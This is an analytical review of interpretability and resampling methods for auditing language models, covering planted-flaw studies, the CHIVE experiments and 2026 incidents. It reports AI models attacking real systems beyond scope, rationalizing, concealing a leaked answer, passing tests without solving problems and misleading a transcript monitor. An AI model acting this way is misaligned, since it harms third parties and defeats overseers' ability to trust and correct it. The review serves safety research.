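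The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts for a technique and collects the answers. Without it, the three techniques were no better than ordinary chat.

Five of the tools used the model's internals: SAEs, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which converts an activation directly into likely next words) and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. How much these tools helped depended heavily on how the target model had been trained. On models trained with documents and with the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with penalties for confessing, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

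SAEs did help in individual cases. One version of the model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent with chat alone identified the bias in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs when it used SAE features about regulation and criticism of government to guide its questions. But it succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with two of the prompting techniques with a helper. An investigator who had tried only the SAE would have overestimated how much the internals were needed.

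### Useful evidence that the agent did not use

While developing their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues had a judge check whether the tools' output gave information about the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on such checks often failed to help the agent, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap. They found three reasons for it.

Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never tried it. In other runs the tool misled the agent. Steering towards honesty often made a model admit to faults it did not have, and the agent then spent its time investigating them.

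The agent also failed to turn good evidence into a hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. One of its SAE features, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, was closely related to this behaviour. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. A judge that knows the answer can recognise such a feature as relevant, but the agent had to come up with the answer itself, as investigators of real incidents do. A tool's score with such a judge is therefore weak evidence of its value to investigators. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent might close some of this gap.

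The scoring was generous in that nine of the ten guesses could be wrong. Every target also had a planted flaw, so the success rates don't measure how often an agent would accuse a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models, but the saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide what they were doing, and five models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

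### The traces that narrow training leaves

Results on model organisms carry over to incidents only if planted flaws are about as hard to find as flaws from ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give a strong reason to doubt this. They studied 33 model organisms that had gone through fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on one narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes or risky financial advice. For each one, they calculated

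δ(j) = average of [h_after(j) − h_before(j)]

where h(j) is the activation at token position j in a middle layer, before or after fine-tuning. The average covers 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the subject, and j runs over only the first five tokens of each sample. When the researchers translated δ into words, between 20% and 80% of the top words at the best position were relevant to the fine-tuning. Adding δ to the activations during generation made the model write text much like its fine-tuning data.

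An agent with these results could identify the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models after sending five prompts. The best agent without them could do so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can improve its predictions on all of them by shifting its activations towards baking, whatever text it is reading. They tested this on three models by replacing the part of the activation along δ with its value from the original model. All three then predicted the fine-tuning data less well, and two of them predicted ordinary text better. This fits the explanation, because a constant shift towards baking should improve predictions on baking documents and worsen them on other text. If only one document in a thousand were about baking, the same shift would worsen predictions overall during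 training, so the model would be unlikely to learn it.

A production model is trained on a huge range of subjects and goals, so its flaws may leave no such constant trace. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad chat training. They could still read a narrow subject when they compared the fine-tuned model with a version from before its chat training, so the narrow fine-tuning had left a stronger trace than the much broader chat training. An investigator who compared two checkpoints of the office agent's model could easily find no such trace, even if training had made the model too trusting of notes.

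Comparing checkpoints doesn't always require their internals. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that an improved method in which a language model describes behavioural differences did about as well as one based on SAEs.

### One quirk, many ways to train it

Minder and colleagues recommend making model organisms more realistic by mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. In their tests, one unrelated document for every ten on the subject was enough to weaken the traces considerably. Szablewski and colleagues got less consistent results. They trained three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, into two models of about 1 billion parameters, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In eight comparisons using an activation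 oracle, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk substantially harder to detect in two, made it easier in two and made little difference in four.

This adjustment may partly explain the disagreement. Mixing also caused one of the models that Minder and colleagues tested to learn the false facts less firmly, and a weaker quirk is harder to read.

Other changes to the training had a larger effect on detection. Szablewski and colleagues built their most realistic versions by adding the quirk to the data from the model's original preference training, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Using an activation oracle, an investigating model identified the quirk in about 11% of attempts on these versions, compared with 41% on average for all the versions trained directly. They also trained fresh models on answers written by models with a quirk. These picked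 up the quirk, but the oracle revealed it only 16% of the time.

These are small models with trivial quirks, and the ranking of training methods changed from one quirk to another. Even so, a tool's high score on one model organism could reflect the method used to train that model, and it is little help in predicting how the same tool will do on an incident.

### CHIVE and behaviours that nobody planted

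Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, avoid planted flaws altogether. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), came out of an Anthropic fellowship programme. It searches for unexpected behaviour in existing models and tests explanations by editing the prompt:

1. The model under study writes 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations between users and chatbots.
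2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags an unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question for recognising it. The question stays fixed from then on.
3. An investigating agent runs about 10 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and a separate model answers the fixed question for every response.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

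In one case, Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the upper limit wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. With the original names, the error was just as common after the agent removed the rest of the script, and it still occurred 73% of the time when a comment in the code explained what the parameters did. Gemma had apparently relied on the parameter names instead of the arithmetic.

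Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured outcomes as ground truth, because the agent's written explanation may be partly wrong. They turn these outcomes into claims that a specific edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more and false if it changed the rate by 15 or less, and they discard the cases in between. With 30 responses on each side of the comparison, the standard error of a difference can be as high as 13 points, so a change of 50 is very unlikely to be chance. The false claims are also plausible, because they come from edits the agent chose to try. After removing claims with vague mechanisms, results that did not reproduce and edits that changed several things at once, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

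### The comparison with reading the transcript

A second agent, the predictor, then estimated the probability that each claim was true, using the transcript, a description of the behaviour and the proposed edit. In the baseline condition it had only this information. In the other conditions it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. Each NLA or SAE call covered up to 32 tokens that the predictor chose. The scores below are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

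| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved on the transcript for any of the three predictors, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions much worse. Karvonen and colleagues tried to overturn this result by varying the number of calls and tokens, restoring the claims they had filtered out, and having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts for each tool. The tools still gave no benefit, including when the researchers repeated the test on Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model, with and without written reasoning.

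The predictor did take the tools into account. With the NLA, Opus changed its verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to "this edit will have no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

In one failure, the predictor drew a reasonable but wrong conclusion from the NLA's descriptions. A user asked what kinds of goals people set on Twitch, a streaming site, without naming a channel. Gemma called a tool with the channel "xqc", the name of a famous streamer. The descriptions referred to examples of famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had recalled the name from memory. But "xqc" was the default value of a different tool in the prompt, and the behaviour disappeared when the investigating agent changed that default. The predictor had been closer to the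 right answer when it had only the transcript.

The NLA did better on a case in which Gemma misexplained code produced by a decompiler (a program that reconstructs source code). The predictor first assumed that the surrounding decompiler output had caused the mistake. But the NLA's descriptions of Gemma's explanation contained the same wrong idea at every token and nothing about decompilers. The predictor correctly concluded instead that Gemma had memorised a false association, which would appear without the decompiler output too.

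The tools usually produced descriptions of the relevant part of the prompt and of the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. The researchers found an explicit statement of the cause in the NLA output for only three of the 479 true claims. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to the transcript-only prediction improved the AUC by just 0.001, so the transcript already contained nearly all the useful information in them.

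CHIVE is also relevant to the suggestion that internal tools are still useful as a source of hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues took four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used interpretability tools to find the cause of a behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. There were only four cases, and whoever wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. Still, the results suggest that an investigator should ask a capable model for guesses before crediting a tool with a discovery.

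### How far the negative result reaches

Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read activations but not change them, because a predictor that could patch or steer the model would be close to running the edit, which would give it the answer. The result is therefore not evidence against patching, ablation or steering. They did not test attribution graphs either. The best possible score is unknown, because some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them.

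The test also favours the transcript, because each true claim concerns something in the prompt that a reader can see. A note in the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, apparently by the co-author Samuel Marks, describes it as a fair test but not the strongest case for interpretability. He expects internal tools to be most useful where behaviour alone can't settle the question, such as whether a model avoided harming someone because it suspected it was being tested. To check that by editing the prompt, researchers would need a scenario that looks real and lets the model do serious harm, which is very hard to write.

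Still, Marks had thought the tools might help on CHIVE, and he lowered his opinion of them when they didn't. A transcript can mislead even when it includes the model's reasoning. Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time. The reason given in its written reasoning was the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show from the top of the list to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. An internal tool could have flagged the show's position in the list as important.

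Developers often use the same tools to support claims about what a model believed, such as that it thought it was legitimate to get around a permission. CHIVE doesn't test such claims directly. But in their summary of the study, Karvonen and colleagues note that this claim is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it thought the act was illegitimate, which is a prediction about a different run. They advise treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive, and separating what a tool revealed from what the transcript already showed.

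An investigator who wants to know whether the note affected the office agent's behavior should first edit the note and resample, because this measures the note's effect. CHIVE's investigations cost about $1.90 each in fees for the investigating models, so expense is rarely a good reason to rely on activation readings instead.

### Ground truth about training

Defenders of model organisms have a good argument for using planted flaws, which critics call unrealistic. These are the only cases in which anybody knows for certain what training did. A test for whether training gave a model some disposition needs examples in which the answer is known. When a flaw arose by itself, nobody can say which of the countless training examples produced it.

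CHIVE provides a different kind of ground truth because it holds the weights fixed and changes only the context. It can show that Gemma's error depends on the parameter names, but not which training examples made Gemma rely on them or whether a different training stage would have prevented the error. Karvonen and colleagues explicitly limit their explanations to behaviour and make no claims about training data or internal computation.

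CHIVE is also limited to investigating behaviours that appear in at least 30% of responses. A deletion that happens in 2% of runs would appear on average 0.6 times in 30 responses, so the screen would miss it, and no edit could lower its rate by 50 percentage points. The prompts are short, at most 8,000 characters in the main set, while an agent's log can be many times longer.

The ground truth in a model organism is incomplete, because researchers know what data they added but not how the weights came to encode it. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that their models kept whatever quirks Llama already had. An agent that reported one of those quirks would have failed the audit even though the fault was real.

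The most promising compromise so far is to put the quirk into the original preference data, as Szablewski and colleagues did. The model learns the quirk alongside everything else in that stage of training, yet the researchers know exactly what they changed and can compare the result with a model trained on the unaltered data. This requires the full data and code for the stage, so they used OLMo, a small model whose training process is completely public. A developer has the same access to its own models, but repeating even one stage of training on a frontier model just for a test would be expensive. The method also covers only that one stage, and Szablewski and colleagues expect flaws from earlier stages to be even harder to find.

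## Incident investigations of 2026 that looked inside the model

Most of the evidence about these tools comes from planted flaws and harmless quirks. In September 2026, Anthropic used two of the tools, the NLA and the T-lens, to investigate real harm that its own models had done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, all in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company. In these exercises, a model has to break into a target machine and bring back a secret piece of information, the "flag". All four prompts included a statement that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts limited which systems the model could attack.

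| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How the run ended | Activation readings reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used leaked credentials to enter a company's database | Ran out of time | Yes |
| Internal research model | Broke into one third party's system | Recognised a real company and stopped | Yes |
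| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Downloaded and changed a real company's user records | The company's server stopped responding | No |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of a third party's machine and read one person's data | Used up its token budget | No |

The Opus 4.6 run took place in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August, by which time a log kept for 30 days would have been deleted. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

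### A claim about belief, withdrawn

On 30 July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, writing that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Its evidence was that Claude regularly called the internet simulated in its reasoning. Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew this explanation. It now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards concluding that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against this. It concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

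The September assessment is more careful about belief. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something, and the company's main conclusions are about behaviour. It found biased reasoning, in which the model read evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working at a task even when that could do harm.

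The written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterward. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, and about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results.

### Three kinds of evidence about Mythos 5

The Mythos 5 run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, each with its own block of reasoning. Early on, the model decided to reach its target through a public software repository, and it spent most of the session trying to get an account there. At action 81, it noted that a check on the registration page "smells like the REAL internet". In the next block, it wrote that going ahead on the real repository would be a real attack and not okay, then concluded it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

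Anthropic compared this reasoning with the model's behaviour in edited replays and with readings of its activations.

| Evidence | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | Evidence the model read as real during the run | 1% |
| | The same evidence read as real when shown in isolation | 79% |
| Edited resampling | Reasoning that called the target possibly real, without and with added signs of a real system | About 11% and 88% |
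| | Actions outside the exercise, without and with those signs | About 45% in both cases |
| | Runs that stopped when a scope reminder came last, or three turns earlier | 90% and 40% |
| Activations | Token positions where the T-lens showed words of uncertainty, in sentences calling the environment simulated and in a matched control | 11.6% and 8.2% |
| | Actions where the reasoning called the environment simulated but an NLA description called it real | 44 of 234 |
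| | Follow-up answers with stable NLA signs of rationalization | 103 of 2,430 |

### What the model wrote and answered

The researchers got the 79% figure by showing each tool output from the run, by itself, to a separate instance of Mythos 5 and asking whether it came from a real or a simulated system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three places. The reasoning treated the evidence as part of the simulation for 72% of actions and did not address whether it was real for 27%.

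Part of the gap arises because the separate instances answered a direct question that nobody had asked the model during the run. But excluding the 27% of cases where the model took no position makes little difference, because it read the evidence as real in under 2% of the rest. The prompt is a more serious complication. The operators had told the model in the incident that there was no internet access, while the separate instances saw only the tool output, so some initial scepticism about signs of a real internet was reasonable. The 78-point gap measures the context's whole effect on the model's judgement, including what a careful reader would have concluded from it.

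The follow-up questions are better evidence of bias because they show how the answers changed during the run. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might fell from about 88% soon after the model committed to its plan to about 15% by action 250, although the model had gathered more evidence in between that the internet was real. The model also admitted possible harm more often, in 27% of answers compared with 13%, when the question came as a private note that operators would not read.

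When the model's answer allowed for some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, it reversed that answer and expressed certainty that the environment was simulated. It stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. As Anthropic points out, two contradictory answers cannot both be honest reports of the same belief. But the model may not have had a settled estimate, and may have produced a new one each time it was asked.

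### What changed when the transcript changed

Anthropic tested whether the model attacked only because it took the internet for a simulation, in which case signs of a real internet should have made it hold back. The researchers resampled five turns from two points: action 58, when the model was still exploring, and action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. They edited or added a preceding tool output to include details such as real or fake certificate information. At action 67, the real-looking details made the model much more likely to write that the target might be real, but they had no clear effect on its actions at either point. In one continuation, the model wrote that the site looked like the real one or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

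Anthropic concludes that awareness of possible harm was not enough to deter the model. The results only partly support this, because the edits may have changed the wording of the model's reasoning more than its overall judgement. When the researchers added a question at the end of these runs, the model acknowledged a possible real-world impact in 17% of cases with real-looking evidence and 10% without it, and the error bars overlapped. Its answers had hardly changed, so it is less surprising that its behaviour stayed the same.

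The behaviour did change after a stronger edit, in which the researchers added a line to the tool output stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. The model then never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. So whether the target was real did affect what the model did, but only when the transcript left no room for doubt. That fits a model that needs near certainty before it will give up on a task, which is still reckless when strangers could be harmed.

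The scope reminder was a user message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. None of the replays stopped without it, while 90% stopped at once when it was the last thing in the context. The share fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity came after the reminder, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the research model's run and the Opus 4.7 run.

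The stopping rate may have fallen because the reminder was further back in the text, or because the text after it showed the model carrying on as if the reminder had not been there. The second explanation fits the evidence better, since a single turn accounted for most of the drop but adds little distance to a log of this length. The investigators could test this by following the reminder with a few turns of harmless activity. If the stopping rate stayed near 90%, the model's own record of ignoring the instruction would be the more likely cause. That would resemble Macar and colleagues' finding that a model kept following biased reasoning copied into a prompt with no hint.

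### What the activations added

The behavioural evidence did not show whether the model had doubts it did not write down. Anthropic looked for such doubts in the model's activations. It considers the results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state.

The T-lens result is a small difference. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of token positions in unhedged sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in the control. Neighbouring tokens in a sentence have similar activations, so the amount of evidence depends more on the number of separate sentences than on the number of tokens. A raised score for "perhaps" also doesn't identify what the uncertainty was about. It might have been about whether the next command would work.

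The 44 NLA signals are more specific. In one case, the reasoning referred to a simulated checkout page, while the NLA described the agent as having just confirmed that a real one had loaded. Anthropic counted a signal only if the surrounding text neither contained the word "real" nor questioned the environment's realism, which rules out the simplest way the log could contaminate the reading. Two other explanations remain. "Real" can mean "working", so an NLA might call a page real only because it loaded properly. The verbaliser could also have supplied the judgement itself. If Anthropic built this NLA in the usual way, the verbaliser was a copy of Mythos 5 that received one activation without the rest of the transcript. Separate instances of Mythos 5 without the transcript called 79% of the tool outputs real, and a verbaliser in a similar position might do the same, whatever the model in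 the incident had concluded.

Anthropic gives a matched control for the T-lens but none for the 44 signals. A useful control would be an exercise that really was simulated and looked equally convincing. If 19% of the actions in that exercise also had NLA descriptions of the environment as real, the signals would not be evidence of hidden knowledge.

The rationalization signals came from the model's follow-up answers. Anthropic took 2,430 answers in which the model described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated, and generated five sets of NLA descriptions for each. An answer counted only if at least three of its five sets had signs of rationalization on ten or more tokens. This screens out many one-off inventions, but some answers could still pass by chance. If each set had an independent 18% chance of being flagged, whatever the answer, about 106 of the 2,430 answers (4%)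 would pass, almost exactly the number found. The rate at which single sets were flagged would show whether the signal was concentrated in particular answers.

The main objection is Anthropic's own benign reading, that a description such as "building a justification for continuing" only summarises the argument the model was writing. An investigator would need evidence that the wish to continue produced the argument to call it a rationalization in the usual sense, and a description of the argument can't provide that evidence.

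None of the methods that Anthropic lists changes activations, so these findings are only correlational. The researchers could have used steering to test the supposed hidden doubt. If the model represented the internet as real but this had little influence on its decisions, strengthening that representation might make the model stop, as the outright statement did.

Anthropic trusts the model's written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. In the same assessment, however, Anthropic withdraws a claim based on written reasoning. Resampling has a better record on this incident because it produced the largest effects and does not depend on what the model says about itself.

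### The research model that stopped

Anthropic considers the internal research model roughly as capable as Mythos 5. In this model's run, the target shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the public internet and used about 50,000 tokens trying to determine whether that internet was real. Its tests produced some mixed evidence. For example, security certificates were genuine, but some replies came back implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet, then attacked neighbouring systems, which it took for other competitors' targets.

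Its reading of the evidence was also biased, though less than Mythos 5's. In its reasoning, the model treated 31% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system, while a separate instance shown the same pieces one at a time chose "real" for 66%. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model concluded in 75% of replays that the internet was simulated, so the mistake was not a rare accident. But when the researchers asked the model about bias, it admitted at least some in every answer, and in 28% of answers it also concluded that the environment was real.

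Near the end of the run, the model recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it. Restarts from that point rarely ended the same way. The researchers then varied what the model saw and wrote, and again counted the restarts that backed off within ten actions:

| Change at the point where the model had stopped | Restarts that backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
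| Real company's name or other details made to look fake | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning begins by asserting a simulation | 0% |
| Reasoning begins by asserting that the situation is real | 100% |

The neutral statement is the right comparison for the last two rows, because supplying the opening of the model's reasoning may affect the outcome whatever the opening contains. Even compared with 14%, asserting that the situation was real had a very large effect. In another test, the researchers gave the model a command for ending the task if its environment had failed, and promised no penalty for using it. When they restarted the model near the point where its target disappeared, it used the command within four turns every time. The lack of such a command may therefore have contributed to the incident as much as the model's views about the internet.

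The activation readings revealed less here than on Mythos 5. NLA descriptions consistently indicated rationalization at one point, when the model had established that its internet access was real but kept coming up with reasons to continue. Elsewhere in the model's reasoning, Anthropic found no evidence of hidden doubts or deliberately withheld uncertainty.

The researchers also asked the model 300 times whether it would proceed if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 answers it indicated that it would not, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it would do. Ten of the 210 met the same threshold for stable rationalization signals. To check whether the signal was spurious, the researchers examined answers in which the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped, and they found no reliable signal in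 them.

The strength of that check depends on the number of control answers. If the control group had been only the 15 left over from the 225, there would have been a 48% chance of seeing no signal even if its true rate were the same 10 in 210. Getting that chance below 5% would take 62 answers without a signal. The control answers also stop, unlike the flagged ones, so they contain no argument for continuing, and the benign reading predicts no signal there either. The check is evidence that the NLA does not produce talk of rationalization at random, but it can't distinguish a rationalization from an accurate summary of an argument.

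The signal also did not separate the two models. It appeared in 4.8% of the research model's answers and 4.2% of Mythos 5's, though Anthropic judges the Mythos 5 incident to be much worse. The models answered different questions, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but they don't support using the signal to measure how misaligned a model is.

### A case where the stated reason mattered

In its reasoning, Opus 4.7 described the target as a real website with real users. It did not claim to be in a simulation, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise network and shared a name with the fictional target. When asked, the model said in 75% of its answers that it had authorisation.

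The resampling results matched this account. In the unmodified transcript, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of restarts. A record showing that the company had existed for years left the rate at about 67%, as expected if the model already accepted that the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and in nearly all of those restarts the model only read information and changed nothing. A firmer message from the user reduced the rate to zero.

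The model's stated reason was still a poor one. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. But the investigators confirmed, by editing the transcript and without examining any activations, that authorisation affected the model's behaviour.

### The UK incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced models, had an incident with Mythos 5 in July. AISI had deliberately allowed the model internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an open-source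 project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses on 23 October. Anthropic replayed the transcript from a point before the attack, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs. Three other models began it in 0 to 13% of runs, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Since all four models continued from the same text, the text alone can't explain the difference.

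Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the researchers edited the model's notes to warn explicitly that its actions could harm real people. When they did this before the attack began, the rate fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and explicit evidence that the developers were real raised this only to 5%. Anthropic again attributes the difference to momentum, saying that the model's own progress notes made the chosen path look already validated.

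AISI's results at first seem to contradict the effect of the early warning. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work, made just as it was about to submit the malicious code. They inserted as many as 16 pieces of information into the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the model was on the real internet. Mythos 5 attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions.

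The two experiments differ in timing and content. AISI's summary came from the moment when the model was about to act, so it presumably still recorded the plan. AISI's 16 additions were mostly facts from which the model had to work out that it should stop, while Anthropic's warning stated the harm explicitly. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack, only 3 of 25 samples continued (12%, with an exact 95% interval of about 3% to 31%), which is close to Anthropic's 13%. The September replays were similar, in that hints about the real internet had little effect and a plain statement had much more.

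Starting from the same edited summaries, Järviniemi and colleagues also either let the model continue or asked it directly whether attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but these additions did not change its behaviour. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in situations where they stated that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and behaviour in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

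Järviniemi and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that only 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, explicitly considered harm. They also listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, but a human who uses such assistants would have one too. Every invalid justification they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is evidence of bias, because careless mistakes would be expected to go in both directions. It is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the maintainer was real, and a model arguing for that conclusion had plenty of valid evidence to use.

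These October results come from replays, direct questions and written reasoning, not activations. Järviniemi and colleagues could read the full chain of thought of every model they studied and run the models without cyber classifiers. With that access, investigators can resample and make counterfactual edits, but they can't fit a probe or run an NLA.

### Better training, or awareness of a test

Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in most of these experiments. In September, Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Replays of the incidents gave less consistent results. When restarted from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined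 to continue every time. But when it took over from the research model as that model began engaging neighbouring systems, Opus 5 almost always proceeded.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of being evaluated. In its September assessment, Anthropic had already credited changes to training, after a search found no single root cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that awareness explains part of the improvement in Opus 5.5, which did not attack in any of their replays. It more often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be undergoing an alignment test, and models that mention this generally do not attack.

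Two easily confused suspicions can have opposite effects on whether a model attacks. A model that suspects its targets are simulated may attack because doing so would hurt nobody. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, every harmful run by Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 followed a statement by the model that its targets were simulated, which was true. A model that suspects its alignment is being tested may instead hold back because its behaviour would be judged. A low attack rate could therefore come from good judgement or from suspicion of an alignment test, and the two would lead to different behaviour in a real deployment.

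Activation readings could help in this dispute, since a model may suspect it is being tested without writing that down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the NLA method to look for such unspoken suspicion, and it could give a first estimate here. Suppressing the representation of being evaluated would give stronger evidence. If the attack rate of Opus 5.5 then rose towards that of older models, while suppressing random directions had no such effect, awareness of being evaluated would probably explain at least part of the improvement.

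### Concealment in Mythos Preview

Anthropic had also used tools for inspecting model internals on real episodes earlier in the year, for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the document in which it describes the model and its tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of the card, describes two episodes in which the investigators used SAE features and a verbaliser. In one, features for backdoors, malware and strategic manipulation were active, and the verbaliser described what the model was doing as "cleanup to avoid detection".

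In the other episode, the model accidentally saw the answers to its task through an overly broad database query. It submitted the leaked value but widened its confidence interval so the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for rationalizing theft, avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active. The verbaliser's description mentioned cheating in a way that kept plausible deniability.

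These readings are easier to believe than those from Mythos 5's package incident because the model's actions support them. The model submitted a leaked answer with an interval chosen to look plausible, which is concealment regardless of what the activations contain. In the package incident, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence. The activation readings there were meant to show that the model held a belief it never stated, and no action corresponded to that belief.

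For the same reason, the tools may have added less to the Mythos Preview findings than the vivid labels suggest. If the phrase about the interval comes from the model's own reasoning, a person could have reached the same conclusion by reading the log. Resampled runs in which the model saw the leaked answer and reported it would help show whether the features responded to the concealment or only to the leak.

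Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the behaviours were attempts to complete users' tasks by unwanted means and did not reflect hidden goals. Neither behaviour appeared in the final version of the model.

### Who could look, and who judged

All the activation evidence in these cases comes from Anthropic's own examination of models it built and sells. Language models also did much of the measuring, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of its graders may be badly designed or calibrated. The company still published findings against its own interest, including the withdrawn claim and the poor results for Mythos 5.

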